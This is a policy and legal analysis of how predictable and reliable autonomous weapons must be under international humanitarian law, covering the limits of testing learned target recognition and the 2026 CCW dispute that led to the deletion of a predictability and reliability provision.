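A technically unpredictable weapon can also have foreseeable effects on civilians. A munition with poor recognition software, sent against a column of tanks in an empty desert, will probably hit either a tank or the ground. Its operator can foresee that no civilians will die, even without knowing which it will hit. Commanders can therefore compensate for some technical unpredictability by choosing the place and time carefully. This is a good argument for limits on the area and duration of a weapon's use, although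 an army fighting in a city has little scope to compensate this way.

A useful requirement has to cover both the machine and its effects. A requirement that covered only the machine would allow the attack near the airport, while one limited to effects would give little guidance to a lawyer who reviews the weapon years before anyone knows where the army will use it.

### Why learned recognition is hard to certify

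Many older homing weapons follow rules that an engineer wrote, such as a list of radar frequencies. Software that learns to recognise targets gets its rules from labelled images. A training process adjusts millions of internal numbers until the software's labels mostly match the developers' labels. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, so a reviewer cannot read the rule to check whether it covers a tank under snow. SIPRI notes a lack of methods for evaluating when and how such systems might fail. These failures can be hard to predict or notice, sometimes until they have caused serious harm.

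The first difficulty is that the conditions in which a weapon is used differ from those in its training data. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recognition program to the news site Defense One. The program had worked well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle. With data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. According to Simpson, it still estimated its accuracy at 90%. Setting the program to report only high-confidence matches would therefore have done little to prevent errors.

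Even small differences between training and test images can lower a network's accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, following the original method as closely as they could. The networks they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Recognition has improved a lot since then. In 2021 OpenAI reported that its CLIP model, trained on a much wider range of images, closed up to three-quarters of the gap between performance on the standard test and on altered versions of it.

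But developers can find varied photographs of dogs much more easily than varied images of enemy vehicles under fire. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field as they did in testing. He calls the resulting failures "known unknowns", because people know that they will occur but not what form they will take. When UNIDIR published the report, he described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Not all of them seem unforeseeable, since anyone could have guessed that a new camera angle might cause trouble, but it is difficult to guess every such change in advance.

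An enemy will also try to create conditions that the developers did not expect. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight American marines tried to approach a robot that had spent several days learning to detect people. Two of them somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot did not detect any of the eight, who needed no knowledge of its software. Hiding from a weapon mostly protects soldiers, but the same weakness might allow an enemy to make a civilian lorry look like a missile launcher.

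Weapons can also affect each other. In April 2003, a few days after the British Tornado was shot down, a Patriot battery destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre's earlier book, *Army of None* (2018), describes a false missile track on the crew's radar, possibly caused by interference from another Patriot radar nearby. Tests of a single battery on an empty range would not have revealed such interference. Testing against an enemy's systems is harder still, because the enemy does not make them available. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* lists such interactions, along with hacking and deception, among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

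Finally, developers cannot assume that old test results still hold after a software update. An update that trains a munition's software to recognise a new type of armoured carrier also changes the internal numbers it uses to recognise every other vehicle. Developers can rerun the old tests, but those may miss faults that the update introduced.

Driverless taxis provide the best public evidence on how well learned recognition works at scale, and much of it is encouraging. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with those of human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for the company, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason.

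Later that year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, sometimes after the company had updated its software to prevent this. The taxis could thus be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault that nobody had expected and that the first update did not fix.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, expects AI weapons to have reliability problems similar to those of self-driving cars, including latent failures and poor handling of uncertainty. It considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because its outputs can vary in ways that developers do not control. For cars, American regulators at least require companies to report crashes that happen while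 the automation is engaged. An analysis of such reports from San Francisco found four general types of crash, one of which involved missed detections.

Waymo learned about the school bus incidents because bus cameras and a school district recorded them. Armies will rarely have such good information. If a munition destroys the wrong lorry twenty kilometres behind the front, the army that fired it may record a successful strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) similarly warns that gaps in validation and too much trust in AI outputs make failures harder to detect in real use.

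### What 300 clean trials prove

Statistics can show how much confidence a clean test record justifies. Suppose a weapon fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If a value of p makes this probability less than 5%, testers who see no failures in n trials can reject that value with 95% confidence. For small p, the resulting upper limit on p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

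After 300 trials without a failure, the army can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%, because a weapon that fails once in every hundred attempts would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To show that the rate is below one in ten thousand, the army would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

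This conclusion applies only to the conditions of the trials. If the army spreads the 300 trials evenly over ten kinds of surroundings, it has 30 for each, and the limit for any one of them is about 10%. If it holds them all on a dry range in summer, it learns almost nothing about how the munition performs in snow. The trials may also be less independent than they appear, as when the munition examines the same vehicle 300 times from nearly the same angle.

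Carmakers face the same problem. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. No army will test a loitering munition on that scale, particularly if each full trial destroys one.

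Developers can get from 300 trials to 30,000 by testing the recognition software without launching the munition, either on recorded images or in simulation. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objects in *Box IV* (2026) that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, which always give the same output for the same input. The objection is partly right. Simulations are good at finding failures in complex systems, and those failures deserve attention. But simulated trials without failures count as evidence only to the extent that the simulation resembles the battlefield, and developers usually cannot check this for situations they have not thought of.

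### When targets are rare

Even with a low error rate, most of a weapon's strikes can be wrong if there are few real targets. Suppose a munition's software examines 1,000 vehicles in a district, of which 10 are enemy armoured carriers and the rest are civilian. It detects 95% of the carriers and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for carriers. It will pick out about 9.5 carriers (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 civilian vehicles (0.02 × 990). About two in three of its detections are wrong, even though the software labels 98% of all the vehicles correctly.

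The same software gives very different results where there is less civilian traffic:

| Vehicles examined | Enemy carriers | True detections | False detections | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 16% |
| 20 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

The munition is the same in each row, so the officer cannot determine which row applies from tests of the munition alone. She also needs an estimate of the traffic. The rows illustrate numerically how technical predictability differs from the predictability of effects.

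Suppose the developers show the software 300 civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. Its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, it would make 9.9 false detections and 9.5 true ones among the 1,000 vehicles in the district, so about half of its detections would be wrong. To be reasonably sure that only about one detection in ten is wrong, the developers would need to show that the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 0.1%. That would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, using civilian vehicles like those in the district.

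Real weapons can do better than these figures suggest. They can scan a vehicle several times, combine cameras with radar, or ignore any vehicle outside a military convoy. Each of these methods reduces false alarms if the errors are reasonably independent. A second camera helps little if it mistakes the same trailer for a carrier as the first camera did.

### Why an attacker needs to anticipate effects

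An officer who launches a munition that will choose its own target has to judge the attack in advance. If she cannot predict what the munition might hit or what the consequences would be, she cannot tell whether the attack distinguishes between soldiers and civilians, or whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

The campaign group Article 36 argues that people who cannot sufficiently understand a system cannot sufficiently predict what it will do, and so cannot make sound legal judgements about using it. It wants an instrument to prohibit such systems. The ICRC compares using them to "blind firing", because the user cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective or limit its effects. Its paper applies this reasoning both to weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and to indiscriminate attacks with otherwise lawful weapons. For example, an officer would make an indiscriminate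 attack if she activated a vehicle-hunting munition without knowing which civilian vehicles might trigger it.

In the busy district, the officer knows the error rates and the traffic, so she can predict that most of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles, and she has to call off the attack. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes to presume that it is civilian, and a detection that is wrong two times in three leaves plenty of doubt. If she did not know the error rates, she would have no basis for judging whether the attack was lawful. She therefore needs predictability to apply the law, and whether the law permits the attack depends largely on the weapon's reliability and the surroundings.

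Proportionality requires more information. To estimate civilian harm, the officer needs to know how many people are likely to be in or near whatever the munition hits, and that number changes during the day. She also has to estimate the military advantage, which may be large for the first radar in an air-defence network and small for the last. The ICRC accepts that she may assess several connected strikes in light of the attack as a whole if, for instance, they all serve to destroy that network. Otherwise she has to consider the advantage of each strike separately, without knowing when or where it will happen.

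The user also has to understand likely countermeasures. The ICRC draws an analogy with laser-guided bombs, where an officer should know that smoke can interfere with the laser. The user of an autonomous weapon should likewise know whether its sensors work at night, in rain or against jamming. This standard seems reasonable because it concerns what the weapon does under certain conditions and does not require an officer to understand the mathematics inside it.

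The ICRC goes further on machine learning. It regards a weapon as probably indiscriminate by nature if its functioning can change after the attack begins so that it applies force in ways the user did not foresee. This is persuasive, since no earlier test would have covered the weapon's changed behaviour. The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion about complex swarms whose collective behaviour emerges from interactions between their members. People could describe that behaviour only in terms of probabilities, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects.

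Commanders already rely on probabilities. Gunners know roughly what proportion of their shells will land within a given distance of the target, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason alone. A swarm is a problem when nobody knows the probabilities, or when they come from tests in very different conditions. If a developer could measure them well for a particular use, the ICRC's reasoning would not rule it out.

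It is less clear whether the user must also be able to explain each output. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. The rules on distinction and proportionality concern what the attacker directs the weapon at and what harm she expects, and do not mention explanations. She may be able to judge both from good test results. The ICRC's paper nevertheless groups understanding, predicting and explaining together, and argues that a lawyer conducting a legal review needs all three.

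### The case against a strict requirement

Every weapon is unpredictable to some extent. Bombs fail to explode, missiles lose their targets and soldiers misread maps. Taken literally, a predictability requirement would prohibit most of the weapons armies already use, so its supporters ask for weapons that are "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable. Opponents can fairly reply that the dispute then becomes how much predictability is adequate.

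IHL does not set a maximum rate of mistaken strikes, and a single figure for all weapons would make little sense because the acceptable rate depends on the traffic where a weapon is used. A 2% false-alarm rate might be tolerable on an isolated front but disastrous in the district with 1,000 vehicles.

States have, however, set numerical limits for particular devices. The CCW, for example, limits the share of scattered mines that may fail to destroy themselves. In 2008 the United States decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded across the intended range of environments. It dropped the deadline in 2017 because it still lacked enough munitions that met the standard. A government can therefore set a numerical test for a weapon, but may abandon it if its weapons cannot pass.

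A further objection is that explanations may be unnecessary or may reduce performance. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, because trials have shown them to be safe and effective. He thought medical AI should likewise be judged first on its proven accuracy. If an unexplainable recogniser makes half as many mistakes as an explainable one, requiring the explainable one could lead to more civilian deaths.

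A medical example also shows why testing alone may be insufficient. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that software for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors had given those patients intensive care. Testing the software on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rules of one of their models. Target-recognition software might similarly learn to classify vehicles near a certain kind of tent as military. It could do well in tests and then misidentify civilian vehicles near a refugee camp.

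Explanations can mislead too. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined methods for highlighting the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. Some methods produced similar pictures even after the researchers had replaced the network's learned values with random numbers. An officer shown such a picture might trust the machine more without understanding it any better.

London's argument is strongest when testers can reproduce the conditions of use many times, as with a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles. It is much weaker for a munition that searches towns in a country where nobody has tested it. Explainability probably helps most during development and legal review, when engineers have time to look for rules like the one about asthma. The case for requiring an explanation is weaker when an officer has twenty seconds to act.

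Opponents could also compare the weapon with a soldier, who cannot fully explain his decisions either and may be frightened or angry. If a machine makes fewer mistakes in the same conditions, civilians could be safer. This argument may already be correct for some narrow tasks. But soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while every munition with the same software has the same flaws. An army could discover on the first day of a war that all its munitions mistake the same model of ambulance for a troop carrier.

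### Turning the terms into a test

In an August 2026 paper on the July draft, ICRC delegates asked states to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", but did not ask for a single pass mark. Such testing would have dealt with the most obvious weakness of the 300 trials. To meet the requirement properly, a defence ministry would have to list the environments in which it expects to use a weapon, test it in each one with people trying to deceive it, and give commanders separate results for each. It would also have to repeat the tests after a material update.

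Ministries could write much of this into contracts. A UNODA-published summary of another SIPRI report describes procurement as the stage when states conduct legal reviews, carry out assurance and specify how people will interact with a weapon. A ministry has the most influence over a manufacturer before it pays. If it waits until after delivery to ask how often the weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for targets, it may find that nobody collected the data.

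Someone also has to choose the surroundings. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) offer a starting point in the UNIDIR publication *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*. It describes possible uses on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and in conflicts involving armed groups. They developed it in consultations with military, technical and legal experts between September 2025 and January 2026. They intended it to help states with legal reviews and technical requirements, among other things, and deliberately drew no legal conclusions.

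Earlier UNIDIR consultations suggest that governments may be more willing to agree on such measures than on the law. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many disagreements about how IHL applies to LAWS are older ones that these weapons amplify, but that states showed significant interest in concrete ways to comply. Two governments that disagree about what counts as a single attack could still both require 3,000 trials with civilian vehicles.

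The officer could receive the result as a one-page summary showing, for example, that the munition mistook 2% of civilian vehicles for armoured carriers in dry farmland by day, and that nobody has tested it in snow or in towns. She would still have to estimate the traffic and decide whether the attack was lawful. She might reasonably launch if there were 20 civilian vehicles in her square, but if there were 1,000, she would know before take-off that most of the strikes would probably hit civilian vehicles.

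## How the predictability and reliability paragraph was disputed and deleted

A provision that was still in the draft on 3 September 2026 would have given defence ministries more reason to collect such test results. It recommended that states make sure their LAWS work predictably and reliably, and that people can trace and explain what the systems do. Most of the recorded argument about these four qualities, which In den Bosch called "the abilities", took place on 2 and 3 September. The record consists of automatic, unofficial transcripts, which need to be read with some care. For example, the United Nations transcript of 3 September gives "Stop Killer Robots" as "Slovakia, Robert".

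### The drafts

The rolling text of 18 December 2025 had already dropped the terms once, and participants in the Chair's January consultations complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The terms were back by the version of 5 June 2026, which the Chair incorporated into the July draft. In September, France and Stop Killer Robots welcomed their return.

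In the July draft, paragraph 39(c) required only an "adequate" level of the qualities it listed, and it covered how a system operates but not its effects. On 11 August the Chair circulated suggestions for further changes, in which the provision became 40(c). He removed "adequate" because he thought it was ambiguous, and added effects because he thought leaving them out was inconsistent.

Israel and France read out parts of the August wording when they proposed amendments, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. In the first half of that wording, states were to ensure that LAWS identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable manner. In the second half, the systems' functioning and effects were to be predictable, explainable and traceable. Both halves were recommendations, because the introductory sentence used "should".

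The Chair changed the provision again overnight. When he presented the new draft on 3 September, he acknowledged that some delegations did not think these were agreed terms of IHL or that states interpreted them the same way. But the paragraph was very important to many others, he said, so he had clarified what the concepts mean and require "in this particular context", according to the United Nations transcript. He also put "adequately" back before "reliable", moved "predictable" entirely to the second half, and dropped "explainable".

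| Version | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling text, 18 December 2025 | None | The four terms are missing |
| July draft, 7 July 2026 | 39(c) | The terms return, with "adequate" as a qualifier; effects are not covered |
| Chair's suggestions, 11 August 2026 | 40(c) | No qualifier; predictable and reliable operation; functioning and effects predictable, explainable and traceable |
| 3 September draft | 39(c) | "Adequately" reliable operation; "predictable" and "traceable" in the second half; no "explainable"; a clarification |
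| Adopted report, 4 September 2026 | None | The provision is gone |

That afternoon the United States said it would prefer to delete 39(c), and Israel agreed. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended it. With six delegations still waiting to speak, the Chair said he assumed none of them had "a magic solution" and set the provision aside for further work. Negotiators removed it before the report was adopted.

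### What each government would have accepted

Opponents of the provision did not all object to the same words. The transcripts of the morning and the afternoon of 2 September give the following positions on the August wording:

| Delegation | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Serious concerns about the whole provision, but testing could assess reliability |
| Russia | Predictability, traceability and explainability are unclear; ready to help define them |
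| China | Delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" |
| Israel | Keep the first half with "sufficiently" or "adequately"; delete the second |
| India | Keep "predictable" and "reliable" with a qualifier; reservations about the other two |
| United Arab Emirates | Require an appropriate level of predictability and reliability; do not treat the concepts as absolute requirements |
| United Kingdom | Add "sufficiently" before "predictable"; keep "explainable" and drop "traceable" |
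| Türkiye, France, Australia, Japan, Singapore | Add "adequately" or a similar qualifier |
| Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium, Austria, Chile, Norway, Mexico, Peru, Spain, Panama | Keep all four terms |

Reliability was the least controversial of the four. China did not object to it, Russia did not list it among the concepts it called unclear, and the United States included it in its own proposal. Russia also used the word in the same speech, arguing that simulations would help ensure the systems' reliability.

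A shorter provision therefore seemed possible on 2 September. Israel and India had indicated that they could work with a text saying only that LAWS should operate in an adequately predictable and reliable manner. China and Russia would still have had to give way on predictability, and the United States would have wanted a clearer link to the rules on attack. Supporters would have kept two of the four terms, all of which were later deleted.

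The Chair's new draft was further from this compromise. It kept "traceable", which Israel and India had opposed, and removed "explainable", which the United Kingdom wanted to keep. It also moved "predictable" to a part of the sentence that "adequately" did not qualify. Türkiye welcomed the return of "adequately" but complained that it no longer applied to "predictable", the word Türkiye was worried about.

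### Why supporters thought it essential

Pakistan made the fullest case for the paragraph. People have to judge from an attack's anticipated effects whether it will comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if they can anticipate how a system will behave (predictability) and it consistently behaves that way (reliability). Other paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigations. In Pakistan's view, neither is possible unless people can reconstruct and explain what the system did. Its delegate called predictability, reliability and the ability to reconstruct and explain a system's actions the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

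The ICRC agreed with Pakistan and called them "bridging concepts". Brazil said that predictability and reliability followed directly from the legal requirement to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and that the other two terms were fundamental to accountability. The next day, Switzerland asked how anyone could assess collateral damage if they could not predict the effects of the system they wanted to use.

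The argument is strongest for predictability. It is also fairly strong for reliability, although an officer can sometimes make up for an unreliable weapon by using it far from civilians.

The link between explainability and accountability is looser. Courts can hold an officer responsible for launching a munition in a place where she knew it made mistakes, even if no engineer can explain the particular mistake. Investigators are more likely to need a record of what she knew, what limits she set and what the munition then did, which is closer to traceability. When Türkiye said it was difficult to establish individual responsibility for strikes by these systems, the Chair replied that this was exactly why the text included terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability.

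The United Kingdom questioned whether "traceable" would do this. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the term refers to reconstructing an AI system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, which makes it closely related to explainability. The delegate said it does not generally refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. On this reading, a weapon could be traceable because its developer had recorded every training image, even if nobody knew which captain had approved the search area. Supporters wanted both kinds of record and would have done better to say so.

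Ireland wanted the text only to mention the concepts so that "our successors" could carry them forward, and it was willing to accept changes to the wording. Norway thought the terms gave enough guidance for a starting point, even if states did not yet understand them in exactly the same way. It added that nobody can ever settle every interpretation of a concept.

### The objection that the terms have no agreed legal meaning

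India said that "explainable" and "traceable" are not terms specific to IHL, that states interpret them differently, and that nobody really knows what they would mean for weapon design. Israel asked what precise standards they set. These objections are correct but limited. The United Kingdom, which was willing to keep some of the terms, agreed that none of them has a distinct legal meaning.

But its delegate also pointed out that they are widely used technical terms that appear in national and multilateral statements on responsible use. The American defence department made "traceable" and "reliable" two of its five principles for military AI in 2020. NATO's 2021 strategy on AI, which all its members endorsed, includes reliability, explainability and traceability. The United States and Türkiye had therefore accepted several of these words as policy. They could still consistently refuse to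 accept them as law, because a government can change its own policy but other governments might cite a shared text against it. It is less convincing for them to say the words are too obscure to use.

Russia said it was ready to work on definitions, either separately or within the provision. The day after, a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered some:

- Traceability means recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
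- Reliability is the probability that the system functions correctly and has the effects people anticipate.
- Predictability means being able to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
- Explainability means being able to understand those things in the same conditions.

These definitions would need some work. For instance, "correct" functioning depends on what the designers intended, and a munition can correctly recognise a bus that is no longer a lawful target. The definitions are clear enough to negotiate over, but no state took them up when the group discussed 39(c) later that afternoon. The lack of definitions was a better reason to write some than to delete the provision.

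A lawyer from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, had accepted that uncertainty about the terms was a valid concern. The lawyer suggested avoiding the terms and writing what they require into other paragraphs, so that the substance would survive even if the group could not agree on 40(c). The ban on uses whose effects people cannot anticipate already covered predictability, for example, and testing covered part of reliability. Traceability was covered least elsewhere in the text, so the lawyer proposed a sentence recommending that states keep operational logs and other records sufficient to review how a system functioned.

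### The missing threshold and the word "adequately"

The August wording did not say how predictable or reliable a weapon had to be. The United Arab Emirates considered both qualities very important for deciding whether a system could comply with IHL, but did not want the group to turn them into absolute or uniform technical requirements. Singapore noted that several delegations were still asking what standard the provision set, so it supported adding "adequately" or "sufficiently". France said such a qualifier came from the group's 2023 report.

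Türkiye said the qualifier mattered because absolute predictability is not realistic for systems that learn. Without the qualifier, the provision could be read literally as demanding a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, including one with a human operator. France similarly said that explainability may not always be fully possible or necessary when a weapon uses machine learning.

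The qualifier "adequately" completely resolves this objection. Supporters did not want a guarantee. Norway thought nobody reading the provision in good faith would find a guarantee in it, but was prepared to consider the qualifier. Pakistan said on 3 September that it was not seeking absolute predictability and was open to any suitable wording. No real disagreement remained about whether learning systems have to be perfect.

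The phrase "adequately reliable manner" gives a ministry little guidance on what standard to meet. The Nottingham delegate said its meaning was unclear, and a manufacturer could reasonably ask what it meant. Australia gave the best answer, although not as a formal definition. It said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with IHL. Whether a munition meets this standard depends on where an officer wants to use it.

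The United States asked for a similar connection, saying on 3 September that the measures on understanding, testing and bias should be clearly linked to compliance with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan, Ireland and Switzerland were open to this, though Switzerland added that a recommendation could also serve purposes beyond compliance. Negotiators could have combined the American and Australian suggestions by recommending that a system be predictable and reliable enough, in its expected conditions of use, for the people planning an attack to apply the rules on attack. This would have given "adequately" a meaning, though it would not have satisfied China.

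The Chair's clarification does not seem to have persuaded the objectors. After reading it, Israel said it was still unclear what standards the terms set, Türkiye still wanted a qualifier for predictability, and the United States still preferred deletion. Russia commented on the testing provision just above 39(c) but not on 39(c) itself, which may mean only that its position had not changed.

### New duties and old law

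The United States said that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system. Israel said that the law requires an attacker to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm using the information available, but does not require the weapon's effects to be predictable. Both worried that including these duties in a report that mostly restates the law would make readers think they were existing legal requirements.

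This objection would be serious if the provision had said "must". It said "should", so Norway replied that the whole paragraph was expressly non-binding, and Ireland said the verb clearly signalled that the text was not suggesting new obligations. Mixing law with good practice in one document could still confuse readers, but the drafters could have fixed this with a heading or an opening sentence.

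Ireland and the ICRC also rejected the premise that the elements should stay within existing law. The ICRC cited the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which restates general rules in one article and adds specific restrictions in the next four. Ireland noted that the protocol contains engineering parameters that general IHL does not clearly prescribe. The precedent is a good one, because if states could agree on how many scattered mines may fail to destroy themselves, they could presumably recommend that an autonomous weapon be reliable. South Korea took a middle position and suggested moving the provision to a separate paragraph in which states would be "encouraged" to follow it, which would have met much of the legal objection while keeping the wording.

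### Sovereignty, secrecy and motives

China gave a different reason for deleting three of the terms. It wanted the group to respect states' jurisdiction and their different national and military circumstances, and to avoid interfering too much in domestic affairs. Any rule about weapons, including the bans that China has accepted in the CCW's protocols, interferes with domestic affairs to some extent. But a recommendation that each state ensure the quality of its own weapons, with no inspections or duty to report, interferes very little.

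In the recorded paragraph-by-paragraph discussions of 2 and 3 September, no delegation objected to the provision on the grounds that explaining or tracing a weapon would reveal how it works. Governments might also fear this, because an enemy who knew which features a recogniser relies on could disguise its tanks accordingly. The United Arab Emirates did raise national security and intellectual property, but in connection with the voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews. Türkiye later stated for the record that nothing in the report required anyone to share source code or training data. The provision, as delegations read it out, would not have required this either, and a ministry could have kept a complete log secret.

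Governments gave these reasons in public, but others have suspected that some governments wanted to keep as much freedom as possible to develop and use the weapons. Stop Killer Robots came close to saying this on 3 September, when discussing neighbouring paragraphs. It warned that the revised text could turn the measures for human control into an optional menu, and said it imagined "that might be the intention of the changes for some".

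The public record gives some support to the suspicion. No delegation had singled out reliability for removal, and none of the stated objections explains why the final text had to omit it. The United States had proposed that states test LAWS "to assess the reliability" of the systems, and Israel and India had been willing to keep the word. But the last bargaining took place in private, and negotiators may have dropped the whole provision simply because they were short of time and could not agree on the rest of it. The deletion alone does not show that anyone wanted unreliable weapons. Ukraine, which supported the paragraph, said that any responsible user must be interested in reliability and predictability.

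### Testing

Testing was less controversial, and it stayed in the text. States argued mainly about how closely the tests should resemble war. The July draft referred to realistic and variable operational environments. In August the Chair removed "realistic" because delegations could not agree on what a realistic simulation was. The word "variable" was also removed.

Several delegations wanted "realistic" restored. Ireland said that purely virtual simulations would not be enough to establish how a system performs in changing situations. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat. The Utrecht delegate objected to the loss of "variable", because an army could then test a weapon in a narrow range of environments unlike those where the weapon would be used. Losing "variable" was probably more serious than losing "realistic", since even an extremely realistic simulation of a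 desert can provide no information about how a weapon would perform in a town.

The Chair said that the language had also changed over time so that the battlefield would not become "a testing ground". Russia then proposed referring to testing "within simulations in the operational environment", which it considered clearer. The phrase could mean either simulations of a battlefield or trials on one. Brazil warned against any wording that might suggest testing in real operations.

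The ICRC rewrote the Russian proposal to avoid this. Under its version, simulations should, as far as feasible, represent the expected operational environment and be able to assess how the system would perform there. India, Belgium, Singapore and Panama supported the ICRC's version. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", because a developer can sometimes establish a weapon's performance by other means.

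By 3 September, Russia had moved closer to the others. Its new proposal referred to "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments", which restored the adjective that Ireland and Mexico wanted and used the plural. The preposition "in" was still a poor choice, but the remaining differences were small. In this case, the technical discussion worked much as the Chair had hoped.

### Bias in the data

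The drafts also recommended measures against unintended bias, meaning systematic errors that come from a system's training data or its models. They specified "unintended" because a recogniser is supposed to treat some objects differently from others. For example, developers might train one on thousands of images of enemy lorries with canvas covers, and on civilian lorries from a country where nearly all have metal sides. The software may learn to treat canvas as a sign of the enemy. If an army then uses it where farmers cover their lorries with canvas, it will mistake those lorries for enemy ones more often than it does other civilian lorries.

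Italy connected this to the disputed terms, arguing that explainability helps the people who develop and use a system find and reduce such biases. In the example, an engineer who could see that the software relied on canvas would know which images to add. Without an explanation, she would have to discover the problem by testing the software on the farmers' lorries, which she might not think to do.

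The United States did not object to measures on bias but said that the drafts did not connect them to IHL. It proposed referring to bias that may increase the risk of a system identifying, selecting and engaging civilians or civilian objects. This wording would make the recommendation more concrete but also narrower, since bias can cause other problems. Norway was willing to include the risk to civilians only as one example. The United States also wanted to cover "other technological components" as well as AI models, which was sensible because a badly placed sensor can produce similar errors.

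Türkiye accepted the paragraphs on bias but did not want anyone to read them as discouraging AI models that can withstand jamming. India supported them as drafted. Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must" because it regarded reducing bias as one of the precautions attackers are obliged to take.

The longest discussion of the wording on 3 September was about how to qualify the recommendation to prevent and mitigate bias. The August version said "as much as possible", and the new draft said "as feasible". The United Kingdom, Switzerland and Belgium thought that the change weakened the text, because a state could decide that the measures were not feasible. When the Chair offered to restore the old phrase, the United States objected to that as well and suggested having no qualifier. The United Kingdom agreed, and the Chair dropped the qualifier.

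Delegations agreed within a few minutes to recommend measures against bias, without any qualifier. They could not agree on predictability even with a qualifier. The verb "should" seemed to give them enough flexibility on bias, and it would probably have given them enough on predictability too.

### What the surviving wording does

In his summary of the adopted report the following week, the Chair said that the measures for reducing risk are based on one requirement, according to the United Nations transcript. People must be able to understand how LAWS are used and what effects to expect from them in different circumstances. The United States had used the Chair's phrase, "can be understood", in its proposal of 2 September. The next day, he put the phrase in his draft in place of a requirement of actual understanding. The change suited the United States, which had wanted to avoid a free-standing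 duty to understand a weapon.

The wording does not specify who must be able to understand the system, so a government could argue that it has met the requirement even if only the manufacturer's engineers can do so. The text's provisions on training and guidance make this less likely, since a commander's instructions should cover a system's capabilities and limitations.

A more important difference is that people can understand a weapon's limitations even if it is unreliable. Suppose a ministry tests a munition in ten kinds of surroundings and finds that in each it mistakes one civilian lorry in five for a military one. After these tests, the ministry's officers can understand the munition's limitations. The deleted provision said the ministry should also make the munition adequately reliable before giving it to them. The surviving text allows the ministry to issue it as it is and leave the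 officers to work out where they can lawfully use it.

Paragraph 32 would still prohibit the officers from attacking if they could not anticipate and limit the munition's effects as IHL requires. Israel had asked to remove "anticipated" from that paragraph too, but the ban seems to have survived. It is stronger in one respect than the deleted provision, 39(c), because it is worded as a prohibition and 39(c) was only a recommendation. Together with the rules on attack, it covers most of what predictability would have added for an officer planning a particular strike.

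Paragraph 32 is less useful to the people who design and buy weapons, because it concerns use and applies when the officer already has the munition. The deleted provision was in a paragraph on measures across a weapon's life cycle, and a ministry could have made it a condition of purchase. Legal reviews fill some of this gap, but a reviewer asks whether the law would prohibit a weapon in some or all circumstances. A mediocre munition that an officer could use lawfully in an empty desert might well pass.

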